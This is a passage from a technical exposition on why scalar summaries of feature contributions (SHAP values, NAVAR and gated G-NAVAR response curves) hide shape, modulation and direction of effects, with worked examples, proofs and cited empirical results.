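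The continuous version is a standard theorem, which Antil, Rohde and Saxena (2026) restate in *A Discrete Cumulative Distribution Transform via Optimal Transport*. Suppose the distribution of $x$ has no atoms, meaning single values shared by a positive fraction of cases. Then exactly one nondecreasing curve turns the distribution of $x$ into the distribution of the contributions, apart from differences on a set of feature values with probability zero. The curve is

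$$g(x) = F_c^{-1}\bigl(F_x(x)\bigr)$$

where $F_x(x)$ is the share of cases with a feature value of at most $x$, and $F_c^{-1}(u)$ is the contribution at quantile $u$. A case at the 30th percentile of the feature gets the contribution at the 30th percentile of the contributions.

For example, suppose $x$ is again uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the true effect is $2x$ clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The effect saturates at both ends, so a quarter of the contributions equal −1, a quarter equal 1, and the rest are spread evenly between them. To recover the curve at $x = 0.25$, we start with that value's percentile, which is 62.5. The contributions of −1 take up the first 25 percentage points, which leaves 37.5 of the 50 points in the middle group. That is three-quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so the recovered contribution is 0.5, which equals $2 \times 0.25$. At $x = 0.8$ the percentile is 90,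 and the recovered contribution is 1, which is on the plateau.

For an increasing effect, the histogram and the distribution of $x$ together preserve thresholds and plateaus, which are lost only when the histogram is reduced to one number. For a decreasing effect, the same method works with one list sorted in reverse.

Recovering the shape of a curve from its contributions requires knowing the distribution of $x$. If $x$ is uniform, a straight line produces a uniform histogram of contributions. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the same histogram comes from $2\Phi(x) - 1$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A reader who has only the contributions therefore can't distinguish a linear effect from a saturating one, even knowing that the effect is increasing.

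We must also know from another source that the effect is increasing, because when $x$ is continuous, the formula produces an increasing curve from any histogram. For example, when applied to the contributions of the V-shaped effect, it returns the straight line $g(x) = x$ with no indication of an error.

Features with a few common values are an exception. Suppose a feature has three levels, and that the 50% of cases at the low level get a contribution of 1, the 30% at the middle level get −3, and the 20% at the high level get 2. An increasing effect would give the lowest contribution to the 50% at the low level, but the histogram shows that only 30% of cases have the lowest contribution, so the effect can't be increasing. Because the three shares all differ, we can also tell which contribution belongs to which level. Antil and colleagues prove a criterion for discrete distributions that generalises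 this check. An increasing match exists only if each cumulative share of the contributions (here 30%, 80% and 100%) is also a cumulative share of the feature (50%, 80% and 100%).

### When contributions scatter around the curve

Sorting assumes that each feature value has one contribution, which fails when interactions or several lags scatter the contributions around the response curve.

In the earlier time-series example where the contribution is $x_{t-2}$, the response curve over the latest value $x_{t-1}$ has a slope of 0.6. But the contributions and the latest values both follow a standard normal distribution, so sorting them and matching their quantiles gives a slope of 1. This slope is too steep because it includes the scatter around the curve as part of the effect.

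Statisticians study this problem as uncoupled isotonic regression. It can arise when a government agency has data on wages and a bank has data on house prices for the same people, but nobody can link the two files. Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution*, assume that the true curve is increasing and bounded, and that the observed outcomes include independent noise with a known distribution. They prove that one can recover the curve by removing the noise from the outcome distribution before matching quantiles. In the time-series example, subtracting the scatter's variance of 0.64 from the total variance of 1 leaves 0.36, which is the variance of a line with slope 0.6.

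The method needs far more data than ordinary regression on pairs. With $n$ cases, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to $\log\log n / \log n$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ when the pairs are intact. Going from a thousand cases to a million cuts $n^{-1/3}$ from 0.1 to 0.01, but cuts $\log\log n / \log n$ only from 0.28 to 0.19. If the distribution of the noise is unknown, no amount of data is enough, because the true curve could be flat and all the variation could be noise. An analyst who still has the feature values is better off keeping them.

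### Equal standard deviations for a line, a threshold and a plateau

Compression can hide differences that the histogram still shows. With $x$ uniform on $[-1, 1]$, compare these effects:

- **Linear:** the contribution is $x$.
- **Threshold:** the contribution is 0 while $|x|$ is below 0.5. Beyond that it is 0.816 for positive $x$ and −0.816 for negative $x$.
- **Saturating:** the contribution is 0.707 times $2x$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$, so it levels off at $|x| = 0.5$.
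- **V-shaped:** the contribution is $2|x| - 1$, as before.

The sizes 0.816 and 0.707 are rounded values of $\sqrt{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{1/2}$, chosen to make the variances equal. The linear effect has a variance of 1/3. Under the threshold effect, the squared contribution is 2/3 for half the cases and 0 for the other half, which averages to 1/3. Under the saturating effect, the squared contribution is 1/2 for the half of cases on a plateau and averages 1/6 for the other half, which also gives 1/3.

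| Effect | Standard deviation | Mean absolute value | Maximum absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.577 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Threshold | 0.577 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Saturating | 0.577 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| V-shaped | 0.577 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Any curve that isn't flat can be scaled to any standard deviation, because multiplying a curve by a constant multiplies its standard deviation by the same constant. A score of 0.577 alone therefore doesn't rule out any shape except a flat line. A simulation by Kuskova and colleagues found that trained models can also give differently shaped curves nearly equal scores.

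The equality also depends on which cases are included. In a group whose feature values lie only between −0.5 and 0.5, the same three increasing effects have standard deviations of 0.289 for the linear effect, 0 for the threshold effect and 0.408 for the saturating effect.

The standard deviation doesn't separate the linear, threshold and saturating effects in the table, but adding the mean absolute value does. Even together, the two measures can't separate the linear effect from the V-shaped one, because both effects have the same histogram. A threshold effect can also match the linear effect on both measures. For example, a threshold effect of size 2/3 that starts at $|x| = 0.25$ is active for three-quarters of the cases, so its mean absolute value is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 0.5$ and its variance is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac49 = \tfrac13$, the same as for the linear effect.

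Every other effect has a threshold twin as well. Suppose an effect has standard deviation $s$ and mean absolute value $m$, and consider a threshold effect of size $a$ that is active for a share $q$ of the cases, half of them on each side. Its mean absolute value is $qa$ and its variance is $qa^2$. Setting these equal to $m$ and $s^2$ gives

$$a = \frac{s^2}{m}, \qquad q = \frac{m^2}{s^2}$$

The mean absolute value of centred contributions never exceeds their standard deviation, so $q$ is never above 1 and the solution always exists. A third number can distinguish curves that share the first two. The maximum, for example, is 1 for the linear effect and 0.67 for its twin.

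In *Function-Valued Causal Influence*, Kuskova and colleagues explain equal scores by noting that different functions can share low-order moments, the averages of $c$, $c^2$ and so on. The table above shows an example of this compression problem. Kuskova and colleagues add that sometimes even the full list of moments doesn't determine a distribution. This is true of some distributions with very long tails, but when contributions stay within fixed bounds, the full list does determine the histogram. The more basic problem for bounded contributions is that the histogram doesn't record which feature value produced each contribution, so the line and the V have the same histogram and therefore the same moments.

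The classical parallel is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points, and all four have almost the same means, variances, correlation (0.816) and regression line ($y = 3 + 0.5x$). When plotted, one looks like an ordinary noisy line, one is a smooth arch, one is a straight line with a single outlier, and one has ten points at the same $x$ and an eleventh far to the right. The correlation and regression line are both calculated from paired $x$ and $y$ values, so the quartet shows that datasets with different shapes can share a few summary statistics even when those statistics use the pairing.

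*Causal quartets* (2023) applies Anscombe's idea to treatment effects. In one set of four conceptual plots, the average effect is always 0.1, but the effect varies differently with a characteristic measured before treatment. It changes linearly in one plot, is zero and then rises steadily in another, reaches a plateau in a third, and is large only in an intermediate zone in the last.

### Does every single number fail?

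Kuskova and colleagues go further and write that such different mechanisms "cannot be inferred from a single scalar summary". This is right about the standard deviation, but too strong as a statement about all scalars. A number that uses the feature values can separate any fixed list of shapes. The correlation between feature value and contribution, for example, separates all five shapes used so far:

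| Effect | Correlation with $x$ |
|---|---|
| Falling line | −1 |
| V-shaped | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.919 |
| Saturating | 0.972 |
| Rising line | 1 |

Another option is a monotonicity score, such as the net change in the curve from left to right divided by its total movement up and down. It is 1 for every increasing curve, −1 for every decreasing one and 0 for the V, so it detects a change of direction but treats a line, a threshold and a plateau alike. (Scores built from derivatives are a related option.)

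A curve outside the list can have the same correlation as one on it. A saturating effect that levels off at about $|x| = 0.2$ instead of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.919, the same as the threshold effect. The upside-down V has a correlation of 0, the same as the V.

No cleverer formula can avoid all such collisions as long as it is continuous, meaning that a sufficiently small change in the curve makes only a small change in the number. For a single number, the proof is short. Mix the line and the V in proportions set by an angle $\theta$:

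$$g_\theta(x) = \cos\theta \cdot x + \sin\theta \cdot (2|x| - 1)$$

At 0° this is the rising line, at 90° the V, at 180° the falling line and at 270° the upside-down V. Turning by 180° always flips the curve upside down. Now let $S$ be any continuous score and define

$$D(\theta) = S(g_\theta) - S(g_{\theta + 180^\circ})$$

Rotating by 180° swaps the two terms, so $D(\theta + 180^\circ) = -D(\theta)$. Because $D$ is continuous and changes sign, it must be zero at some angle, where a curve and its upside-down version have the same score. For the correlation, which equals $\cos\theta$ here, this happens at the V. For the standard deviation, it happens at every angle because all the curves on the circle have a variance of 1/3.

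Using more numbers doesn't remove the problem. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from an $n$-dimensional sphere to $n$ numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same $n$ numbers. Suppose an analyst computes ten continuous summaries of curves mixed from eleven independent shapes, meaning that no shape is a mixture of the others. If the weights range over a ten-dimensional sphere, opposite points correspond to a curve and its upside-down version, so some such pair agrees on all ten summaries. Unrestricted response curves include any number of independent shapes, so no finite set of continuous summaries can distinguish every curve.

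The conclusion is false without the continuity condition. The heights of a continuous curve at the rational values of $x$ determine the whole curve, and interleaving the decimal digits of all those heights gives a single number that identifies it. But this number jumps when one height moves from just below 0.5 to 0.5, because a string of nines turns into zeros, so estimation error would make it unusable.

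The theorem guarantees that some different curves receive the same number, but they may not be curves that anyone expects to meet. It also doesn't apply in the same way to a family with only a few adjustable constants. Straight lines through a known centre differ only in slope, so the slope identifies each one. The two-sided threshold effects above have two constants, the cut-off and the size, and no single number that varies continuously with them can identify both. The standard deviation and the mean absolute value together can, if the effect is already known to be a two-sided threshold and its direction is known. The formulas for $a$ and $q$ then give the size and the share of cases beyond the cut-off, and with $x$ uniform on $[-1, 1]$ the cut-off is $|x| = 1 - q$. However, these two numbers can't show whether an effect has a threshold.

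## Effects that hold only under some conditions

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model on the health records of 14,407 Americans to predict their risk of death, and plotted the SHAP value of systolic blood pressure against the pressure. The curve turns upward once the pressure passes a certain point, so the effect depends on the pressure itself. It also depends on age: a reading of 180 mmHg raises the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, so people with that reading are spread out vertically in the plot.

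A regime is a range of conditions within which an effect behaves in one way. If the feature itself sets the regime, as with the drug that does nothing below 20 mg, a single response curve can show it, because the flat part and the jump lie at different points along the same axis. If another variable sets the regime, the effect is modulated. Two cases with the same feature value can then get different contributions, so we need a family of curves, one per regime. In *Function-Valued Causal Influence*, Kuskova and colleagues define the curve for regime $r$ as

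$$g_{ij}(x \mid r) = E\bigl[\,c^{\,i \to j}_t \mid X^{(i)}_{t-1} = x,\ r_t = r\,\bigr]$$

This is the edge's response curve again, averaged only over the time steps that fall in regime $r$.

### A strong effect in summer or a weak one all year

Suppose three cities forecast their electricity demand from $x$, how many degrees warmer a day is than normal for the date. Assume that $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 °C in every season, so it is independent of the season. The contribution of $x$ is its whole effect, including how that effect depends on the season.

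| City | Effect of one extra degree (megawatts) | Standard deviation of contributions | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 all year | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | +2 in the summer quarter, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | +1 in the warm half of the year, −1 in the cold half | 1 | 0.80 |

In city B the squared contribution is $4x^2$ on a quarter of the days and 0 on the rest, so the variance is $\tfrac14 \times 4 = 1$, as in city A. The mean absolute value is $\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 0.80 = 0.40$, where 0.80 is the average of $|x|$. In general, a slope $b$ that applies in a share $q$ of the cases gives

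$$\operatorname{sd}(c) = |b|\sqrt{q}\,\operatorname{sd}(x), \qquad E|c| = |b|\,q\,E|x|$$

A strong local effect therefore gets more weight under the standard deviation than under the mean absolute value, as the rare gene variant does. Neither number indicates that temperature matters in the city only in summer, when its mean absolute contribution is 1.60, twice that of city A.

A strong local effect can get the same scalar score as a weak global one, which Kuskova and colleagues list as one of the failures of such scores. Lundberg and colleagues found strong local effects in their mortality model, where many medical tests had long tails of large contributions. A test with a low mean absolute SHAP value could therefore still strongly affect the model's prediction for a few people.

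The full histogram separates city A from city B, because three-quarters of B's contributions are exactly 0. But it doesn't show which condition turns the effect on. An increasing curve that is flat while $|x|$ is below 1.15 and steep beyond that gives the same histogram, so the zeros could equally mean that only unusually warm or cold days matter. Cities A and C have identical histograms, because reversing the sign of $x$ on half the days leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. A plot of C's contributions against $x$ shows two crossing lines that average to 0 at every temperature.

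SHAP values would change these numbers by giving the season a share of the interaction. In city B, revealing the temperature first changes the expected demand by $0.5x$, since the average slope is 0.5. Revealing it second, when the season is already known, changes the expected demand by $2x$ in summer and by 0 otherwise. The SHAP value of temperature is the average over the two orders, which is $1.25x$ in summer and $0.25x$ in the rest of the year. So temperature gets a nonzero contribution on winter days, when it has no effect on the forecast.

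### Additive models exclude modulation

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), by Friedman and Popescu, defines an interaction between two variables by asking whether the change in the prediction from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. In an additive model it never does. If the prediction is $\beta + f_1(x) + f_2(r)$, moving $x$ from $a$ to $b$ changes it by

$$f_1(b) - f_1(a)$$

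and $r$ has dropped out. The converse also holds, as *Function Trees* (2024) also notes: a function without an interaction between two variables is a sum of two functions, each of which leaves one of them out.

Gao and Sun (2026) give an example in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. When one feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 100, 90 and 70 if a second feature is 0, and 120, 110 and 90 if it is 1. The second feature adds 20 in every case, so the predictions are additive, even though the effect of the first feature is curved. If the prediction when the first feature is 3 and the second is 1 were 130 instead of 90, the second feature would add 60 there, and no sum of separate functions of the two features could produce all six predictions.

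If we fit an additive model to the three cities by least squares, with unlimited data, it learns the average slope in each: 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in C. City B's forecasts then respond too weakly to temperature in summer and too strongly in the rest of the year, and the forecast errors retain 75% of the variance that temperature causes. In city C, temperature's score is 0. Neither a summary of the contributions nor a curve drawn from them can recover the seasonal pattern, because the fitted model does not contain it.

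City C is a special case because its two slopes cancel exactly. If the slope were positive on 60% of the days instead of 50%, the average slope would be 0.2 and temperature would keep a small score. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) bases a method on such traces, which it calls effect footprints. The method first identifies variables with an effect of their own, then searches for interactions only among them. According to the paper's theory, footprints vanish only under special symmetries, described there as rare in practice. A footprint shows that a variable is worth examining, but a slope of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether the effect is seasonal.

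NAVAR does not let one series change the effect of another, though it does allow such interactions among the past values of a single series. Bussmann and colleagues justify adding up the series by arguing that additive models usually approximate dependence on several series well. Coppedge and colleagues keep the additive form because it gives each predictor a separate contribution that they can inspect, like a coefficient in a linear model. But if one splits the response curves of such a model by the level of another variable, holding all other inputs fixed, as Kuskova and colleagues do for democracy data, the curves can differ in height but not in shape.

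Whether other features modulate an effect also depends on the scale of the prediction. Gao and Sun look for interactions in French motor insurance on the logarithm of the claim rate, where the insurer's tariff is additive, so a risk factor adds a constant. On the original scale, the same factor multiplies the claim rate, so it adds more claims for drivers whose rate is already high.

### Gates

One way to allow modulation is to let each slope depend on another variable. Fan and Zhang, writing in 1999, studied models of the form

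$$Y = \sum_j a_j(U)\,X_j + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is the variable that sets the slopes. City B fits this form, with $a(U) = 2$ in summer and 0 otherwise. But for any given $U$, the effect of each $X_j$ must be a straight line.

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, drop that restriction. Their model, G-NAVAR, multiplies each NAVAR contribution by gates, which are functions of other series:

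$$\hat X^{(j)}_t = \beta_j + \sum_i f_{ij}\bigl(X^{(i)}_{t-K:t-1}\bigr) \prod_{k \in M_{ij}} g_{ijk}\bigl(X^{(k)}_{t-K:t-1}\bigr)$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the set of series that modulate the edge $i \to j$, and the subscript $t-K:t-1$ stands for the last $K$ values. Each gate is positive and averages 1. If every gate always equals 1, the model is ordinary NAVAR. For city B, the base function would be $0.5x$ and the gate would be 4 in summer and nearly 0 otherwise. Because gates are positive, they can strengthen or weaken an effect but not reverse it. A seasonal gate on the temperature edge therefore can't produce the two slopes of city C.

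In a simulation with two true modulators, G-NAVAR found both in none of five runs with 1,000 time steps, four of five with 5,000, and all five with 25,000 or more. With 100,000 steps, its mean squared error was 0.0102, close to the noise variance of 0.01, while an additive model's error stayed at 0.172. The gated form wasn't essential, since in a separate comparison a model with an unrestricted function for every pair of variables forecast equally well and found the interactions in 15 of 15 runs, against 12 of 15 for G-NAVAR. The reason to use gates is that they make it possible to prove when the data determine the modulators.

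### Different modulators that fit equally well

Suppose two weather stations always record the same temperature, and both readings are candidate modulators of one edge. A gate proportional to $e^{T_1}$ on the first reading, a gate proportional to $e^{T_2}$ on the second, or the square roots of both together change the effect in the same proportion on every day in the data. One fitted model would name the first station as the modulator and another would name the second. Kuskova and colleagues prove this for any two candidates with $x_\ell = \alpha x_k$. Gates proportional to $e^{ax_k}$ and $e^{bx_\ell}$ then multiply to

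$$e^{ax_k} \cdot e^{bx_\ell} = e^{(a + \alpha b)x_k}$$

so the data determine only $a + \alpha b$, not $a$ and $b$ separately. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two readings never differ.

The same ambiguity can make it hard to tell whether a feature's effect changes with its own value or with another variable. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the functions $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ agree on all the data. But the slope with respect to $x_1$ depends on $x_1$ in the first function and on $x_2$ in the second. Friedman and Popescu warned in 2008 that even a highly accurate model can represent a curved effect of one variable as an interaction with a correlated one.

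If $x_1$ only partly predicts $x_2$, conditioning on $x_1$ alone still makes some of the effect of $x_2$ look like an effect of $x_1$. Even when the inputs are independent, the terms for overlapping edges may not be unique. If two edge terms can be any functions of their variables and share a modulator, we can add a function of that modulator to one term and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction.

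Kuskova and colleagues prove that the edge terms, modulators and gates are unique if the edges can't trade variation in this way, the functions are continuous, and every combination of values within the inputs' ranges can occur. They allow shared modulators under further assumptions. The theorem assumes that the expected value of the target is known exactly for every input, so it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite sample will find the right modulators.

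### Checking the inputs and refitting the model

To see before training whether the candidate modulators vary separately enough, Kuskova and colleagues compute the effective rank of the covariance matrix of their past values:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along each independent direction. For two standardised variables with one lag and correlation $\rho$, the eigenvalues are $1 + \rho$ and $1 - \rho$, so the effective rank is $2/(1 + \rho^2)$. The effective rank is 2 when the variables are uncorrelated, 1.10 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 1 when they are identical.

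In a simulation with two modulators and two lags, the effective rank, which can be at most 4, fell from 3.00 to 1.54 as the modulators became more correlated. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, the right modulators were not found in any of the ten runs. The rank started below 4 because successive values of the same series were correlated, which lowers the rank without making the series hard to tell apart. There is therefore no universal cut-off between safe and unsafe ranks.

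A high covariance rank doesn't show that the data cover most combinations of feature values, because covariance captures only linear dependence. If $x_1$ is symmetric around 0 and $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, the two are uncorrelated and, once standardised, their covariance matrix has the maximum rank of 2. Yet all the data lie on a single curve, so most combinations of the two values never occur.

Kuskova and colleagues therefore add a check after training, in which they fit the model twice from different random starting points (seeds) and compare the modulators. Disagreement is strong evidence that the finding is unreliable. Agreement is only weak support, because both fits could produce the same wrong modulator, for example if the true interaction involves more variables than the gates allow.

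Gao and Sun use a stricter test in which the two models learn from separate halves of the training data, so they don't share sampling noise. In the French insurance data, the interaction between vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest in one model, but the other model reproduced only 3% of its pattern. Two models trained on the same policies with different seeds might well have agreed on it.

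Gao and Sun prove that using separate data does not remove errors that the learning method makes every time. In simulations with 50 features and no interactions, pairs of neural networks agreed on an average of 403 false interactions out of 1,225 candidates. Nearly all were tiny, and requiring a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions removed them. False interactions involving features correlated with the truly interacting ones were harder to remove. When two features were noisy copies of the interacting ones, boosted trees reported two false pairs alongside the true one in 19 of 20 runs.

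### Air quality, development and stock markets

Kuskova and colleagues applied both checks to three real datasets. They ranked the modulators of each edge by the average of $(g - 1)^2$, which measures how far the gate $g$ is from 1, the value that leaves the effect unchanged. This average is also a single number, so it doesn't show whether the modulator strengthens or weakens the effect.

| Data | Expected modulation | Effective rank | Result |
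|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air, ozone | Temperature changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone | 4.04–4.12 | Temperature ranked first at all four sites |
| Beijing air, particles | Wind changes the effect of fine particles on coarser ones | At most about 3.02 | Wind never ranked first |
| Development indicators | Investment changes the effect of resource rents on growth | 4.47 | The two seeds chose different modulators |
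| Stock-market volatility | The S&P 500 changes how volatility spreads between other markets | 1.49–1.97 | Seeds agreed 44% of the time |

The ozone result is the most convincing. Temperature exceeded the runner-up by a factor of 2.0 to 59.3, and its role fits textbook chemistry. However, the four sites share regional weather, so their results are not independent. Temperature may also be a proxy for sunlight, which drives ozone formation and tends to be strong on hot days.

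The particle result is harder to interpret. Kuskova and colleagues count it as a failure predicted by the low rank, but dewpoint, a measure of humidity, came first at three of the four sites. That could be a real effect, since particles swell in moist air, and the expectation about wind could have been wrong. G-NAVAR's forecast error was 4 to 19% lower than the additive model's in six of the eight Beijing cases.

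Kuskova and colleagues had predicted that investment would come first with both seeds for the development data, which cover 265 countries and other units from 1970 to 2023. Investment came first with one seed and trade openness with the other, and the gates' slopes changed sign between seeds. The additive model also had a lower forecast error, 1.19 against 1.26. They conclude that the inputs were rich enough but that there was no stable interaction to find. The evidence for rich inputs is unclear, because they report an effective rank of "4.47 of 4", and an effective rank can't exceed the number of dimensions.

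The volatility data cover eight stock indices over 2,615 trading days, with correlations between markets as high as 0.94. Kuskova and colleagues predicted that the model would not find modulators reliably, and the S&P 500 ranked first for only 5 of 12 edges. They also expected the top modulator in each fit to lead only narrowly, but it exceeded the runner-up by a factor of 1.9 to 5.8. An analyst who trained the model only once would have seen a clear leader, with no sign that training with another seed would often produce a different one.

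## Direction and reversal of an effect

Squaring a number or taking its absolute value removes its sign, so a helpful effect and its exact reverse have the same standard deviation and mean absolute value. If each extra hour of exercise lowered the five patients' predicted fall in blood pressure by 1 mmHg instead of raising it by 1 mmHg, neither number would change.

Averaging the contributions without squaring them doesn't recover the direction, because centred contributions average zero whatever the effect. The average over a subset of cases can differ from zero, as it does for the dose contributions of patients C, D and E, but it depends on which cases are included. To find the direction, we have to compare cases with high and low values of the feature. The exercise contribution averages 1.5 for patients who exercise for three or four hours and −1.5 for those who exercise for an hour or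 less, so the effect is rising.

### Crossing zero and reversing slope

A "sign-changing" effect could be one whose contributions change sign or one whose slope does. The first happens with every feature that has any effect on the predictions, because contributions that vary and average zero must be negative for some cases and positive for others. Only some effects reverse slope. The line and the V from earlier, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, show the difference:

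| Effect | Where the contribution crosses zero | Where the slope reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Line, $x$ | 0 | Nowhere |
| V, $2\lvert x\rvert - 1$ | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0, where the contribution is −1 |

The sign of a contribution depends on how a case compares with the average case, while the sign of the slope is the direction the prediction moves if the feature increases. Patient B, who doesn't exercise, has an exercise contribution of −2, but more exercise would increase B's predicted fall. On the V, a case at $x = -0.75$ has a contribution of 0.5, but raising $x$ slightly would lower the prediction.

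Zero crossings also move when the group of cases changes. If we keep only cases with $x$ between −0.5 and 1 and centre the contributions again, the line crosses zero at 0.25 instead of 0. The V crosses zero at about −0.42 and 0.42 but still turns at 0.

Kuskova and colleagues use "sign-changing" in their simulations to mean that the slope reverses. Their example function equals $-x$ when $|x|$ is below 0.6 and $x$ beyond that, so it falls in the middle and rises on both sides.

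The effect of GDP per capita on democracy that Coppedge and colleagues found appears to be a real example of reversal. They describe the effect as negative at low levels of development and positive at higher ones. This would also fit a curve that rises throughout and crosses zero, but such a curve would normally give their linear model a positive coefficient, and they found no effect with that model ($p = 0.59$). They explain the null result by opposing segments that cancel, which requires the slope to change sign. The finding is fairly stable, since the edge between GDP per capita and democracy stayed in the final network in four of five training runs.

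Their results also show that adding one sign to a score isn't enough to tell effects of different shapes apart. GDP per capita and the institutionalization of political parties both have a score of 0.033 and a plus sign for their effect on democracy. The party effect is roughly linear in less democratic countries and levels off in more democratic ones, whereas the GDP effect reverses direction. Coppedge and colleagues get each sign by averaging slopes within three levels of democracy and then combining the averages. All 84 edges in the final network keep the same sign at all three levels. Even the GDP edge does, because its effect reverses within each level as GDP per capita changes.

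### The φ-table

Kim and colleagues designed the φ-table to show a direction beside each feature's importance. They rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top few. They then rescale those features and the model's predictions to standard deviation 1, and fit a linear regression of the predictions on the features. Each row of the table gives a feature's SHAP importance and rank, and its coefficient with a standard error, confidence interval and p-value. They also report how stable the coefficients are when they resample the cases, and the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the predictions that it reproduces.

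Here is part of their table for a random forest that predicts median house values in California, where the regression has a fidelity of 0.765:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval | Direction | Stability (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | Positive | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | Ambiguous | 0.149 |
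| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | Negative | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | Negative | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | Positive | 0.968 |

Average occupancy is the second most important feature, but its coefficient could be positive or negative, which the ranking alone would have hidden. The table doesn't show why the sign is uncertain. The effect might reverse or depend on other features. A few districts with extreme occupancy could also flatten the regression line even if the effect falls steadily over the normal range. That would fit the coefficient's standard error of 0.048, which is three times the next largest in the table.

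Kim and colleagues prove that importance and direction are different quantities. Their proposition states that one feature can have a larger mean absolute SHAP value than another but a smaller coefficient, even a coefficient of exactly 0. The proof uses two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the first of them symmetric around 0, and the function

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\bigl(X_1^2 - E[X_1^2]\bigr) + cX_2$$

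This function is additive, so the SHAP values are its two terms. The importances are $|a|\,E\bigl|X_1^2 - E[X_1^2]\bigr|$ and $|c|\,E|X_2|$, and a large enough $a$ puts $X_1$ first. Because the features are independent, the coefficient of each one, before the predictions are rescaled, is the average of the feature times $f$:

$$E[X_1 f] = a\,E[X_1^3] - a\,E[X_1]\,E[X_1^2] + c\,E[X_1]\,E[X_2] = 0, \qquad E[X_2 f] = c$$

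The term $E[X_1^3]$ is zero because each positive value of $X_1$ has an equally likely negative counterpart.

With standard normal features and $a = c = 1$, the function is $(X_1^2 - 1) + X_2$. The mean absolute contributions are about 0.97 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$, while the regression coefficients are 0 and 1. The predictions have a variance of 2 + 1 = 3, so after rescaling, the φ-table would show coefficients of 0 and $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. Its fidelity would be one-third, because the regression captures none of $X_1$'s effect. Low fidelity is a useful warning, but it applies to the whole table and doesn't identify the feature responsible.

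### How well the φ-table works

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues built a function with two linear features, a symmetric curved one, an interacting pair, two features that largely duplicated others, and a noise feature. Over 100 repetitions, the rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficient averaged only 0.46. The table always showed the correct signs for the linear features, but about 7% of the time it showed a strong direction for features that had none. About 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. That share reflects how many such features the experiment included, so it doesn't estimate how common they are in practice.

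The problem was milder in ordinary data. Across seven datasets with their original targets, the average share of top features with an ambiguous direction ranged from 0% for two datasets to 36% for bike rentals. A feature with a clear direction can still have a strongly curved effect. In the aerofoil noise data, every top feature had a clear direction, but the regression explained only 64% of the variance in the predictions.

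A separate test on the same seven datasets, with artificial targets, measured how often the coefficients had the right sign. The sign was right 91 to 100% of the time in six datasets and 75% in the California data, where the nominal 95% intervals also contained the reference value only 75% of the time. The reference was a linear coefficient computed on the full sample, so the test measures how well the table estimates the best straight line and can't detect a curve that changes direction.

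A coefficient's sign also depends on which other features are in the regression. In the φ-table for a building's heating load, surface area and relative compactness both have negative coefficients. But for a given volume, a building with more surface area is less compact, so an architect can't raise one while holding the other fixed. Correlated predictors might also explain a result from Coppedge and colleagues. In their neural model, democracy raises literacy with an effect that levels off, while their linear model gives the opposite sign. They argue that the linear model fails on such effects because it averages strong and weak segments. Averaging can explain a coefficient near zero but not a negative one, because slopes that are all positive or zero can't have a negative average.

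### Correlation as a measure of direction

A simpler repair is to report the correlation $r$ between a feature's values and its contributions next to the usual score. In an additive model with independent features, the φ-table's coefficient is this correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations:

$$\beta_j = r_j \cdot \frac{\operatorname{sd}(c_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(f)}$$

A coefficient of 0.3 could come from a modest linear effect or a large curved one, and reporting $r$ separately distinguishes them.

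Among the equal-variance effects described earlier, the correlation clearly distinguishes the V (0) from the others, but it is similar for the line (1.00), the saturating effect (0.97) and the threshold (0.92). The square of the correlation is the share of the contributions' variance that a straight line reproduces, which is 84% for the threshold and 95% for the saturating effect. A trained neural network rarely learns a perfectly straight line even when the true effect is linear, so a correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence of saturation.

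If an effect never falls and isn't constant, the correlation between feature value and contribution is positive, because the case with the higher feature value in any pair has a contribution at least as high. So if the contributions lie on a single curve that isn't flat, a correlation of exactly 0 means that the curve turns somewhere. This doesn't necessarily hold when they lie on more than one curve. In City C, warm days raise electricity demand for half the year and lower it for the other half, and the correlation is 0 although neither of the two lines turns.

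Other values say much less about reversal. The table below assumes a standard normal feature.

| Effect | Cases on a falling stretch | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 50% | 0 |
| $(x+1)^2$ | 16% | 0.82 |
| $-x$ if $\lvert x\rvert < 0.6$, otherwise $x$ | 45% | 0.90 |
| 1 for the top 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | None | 0.27 |

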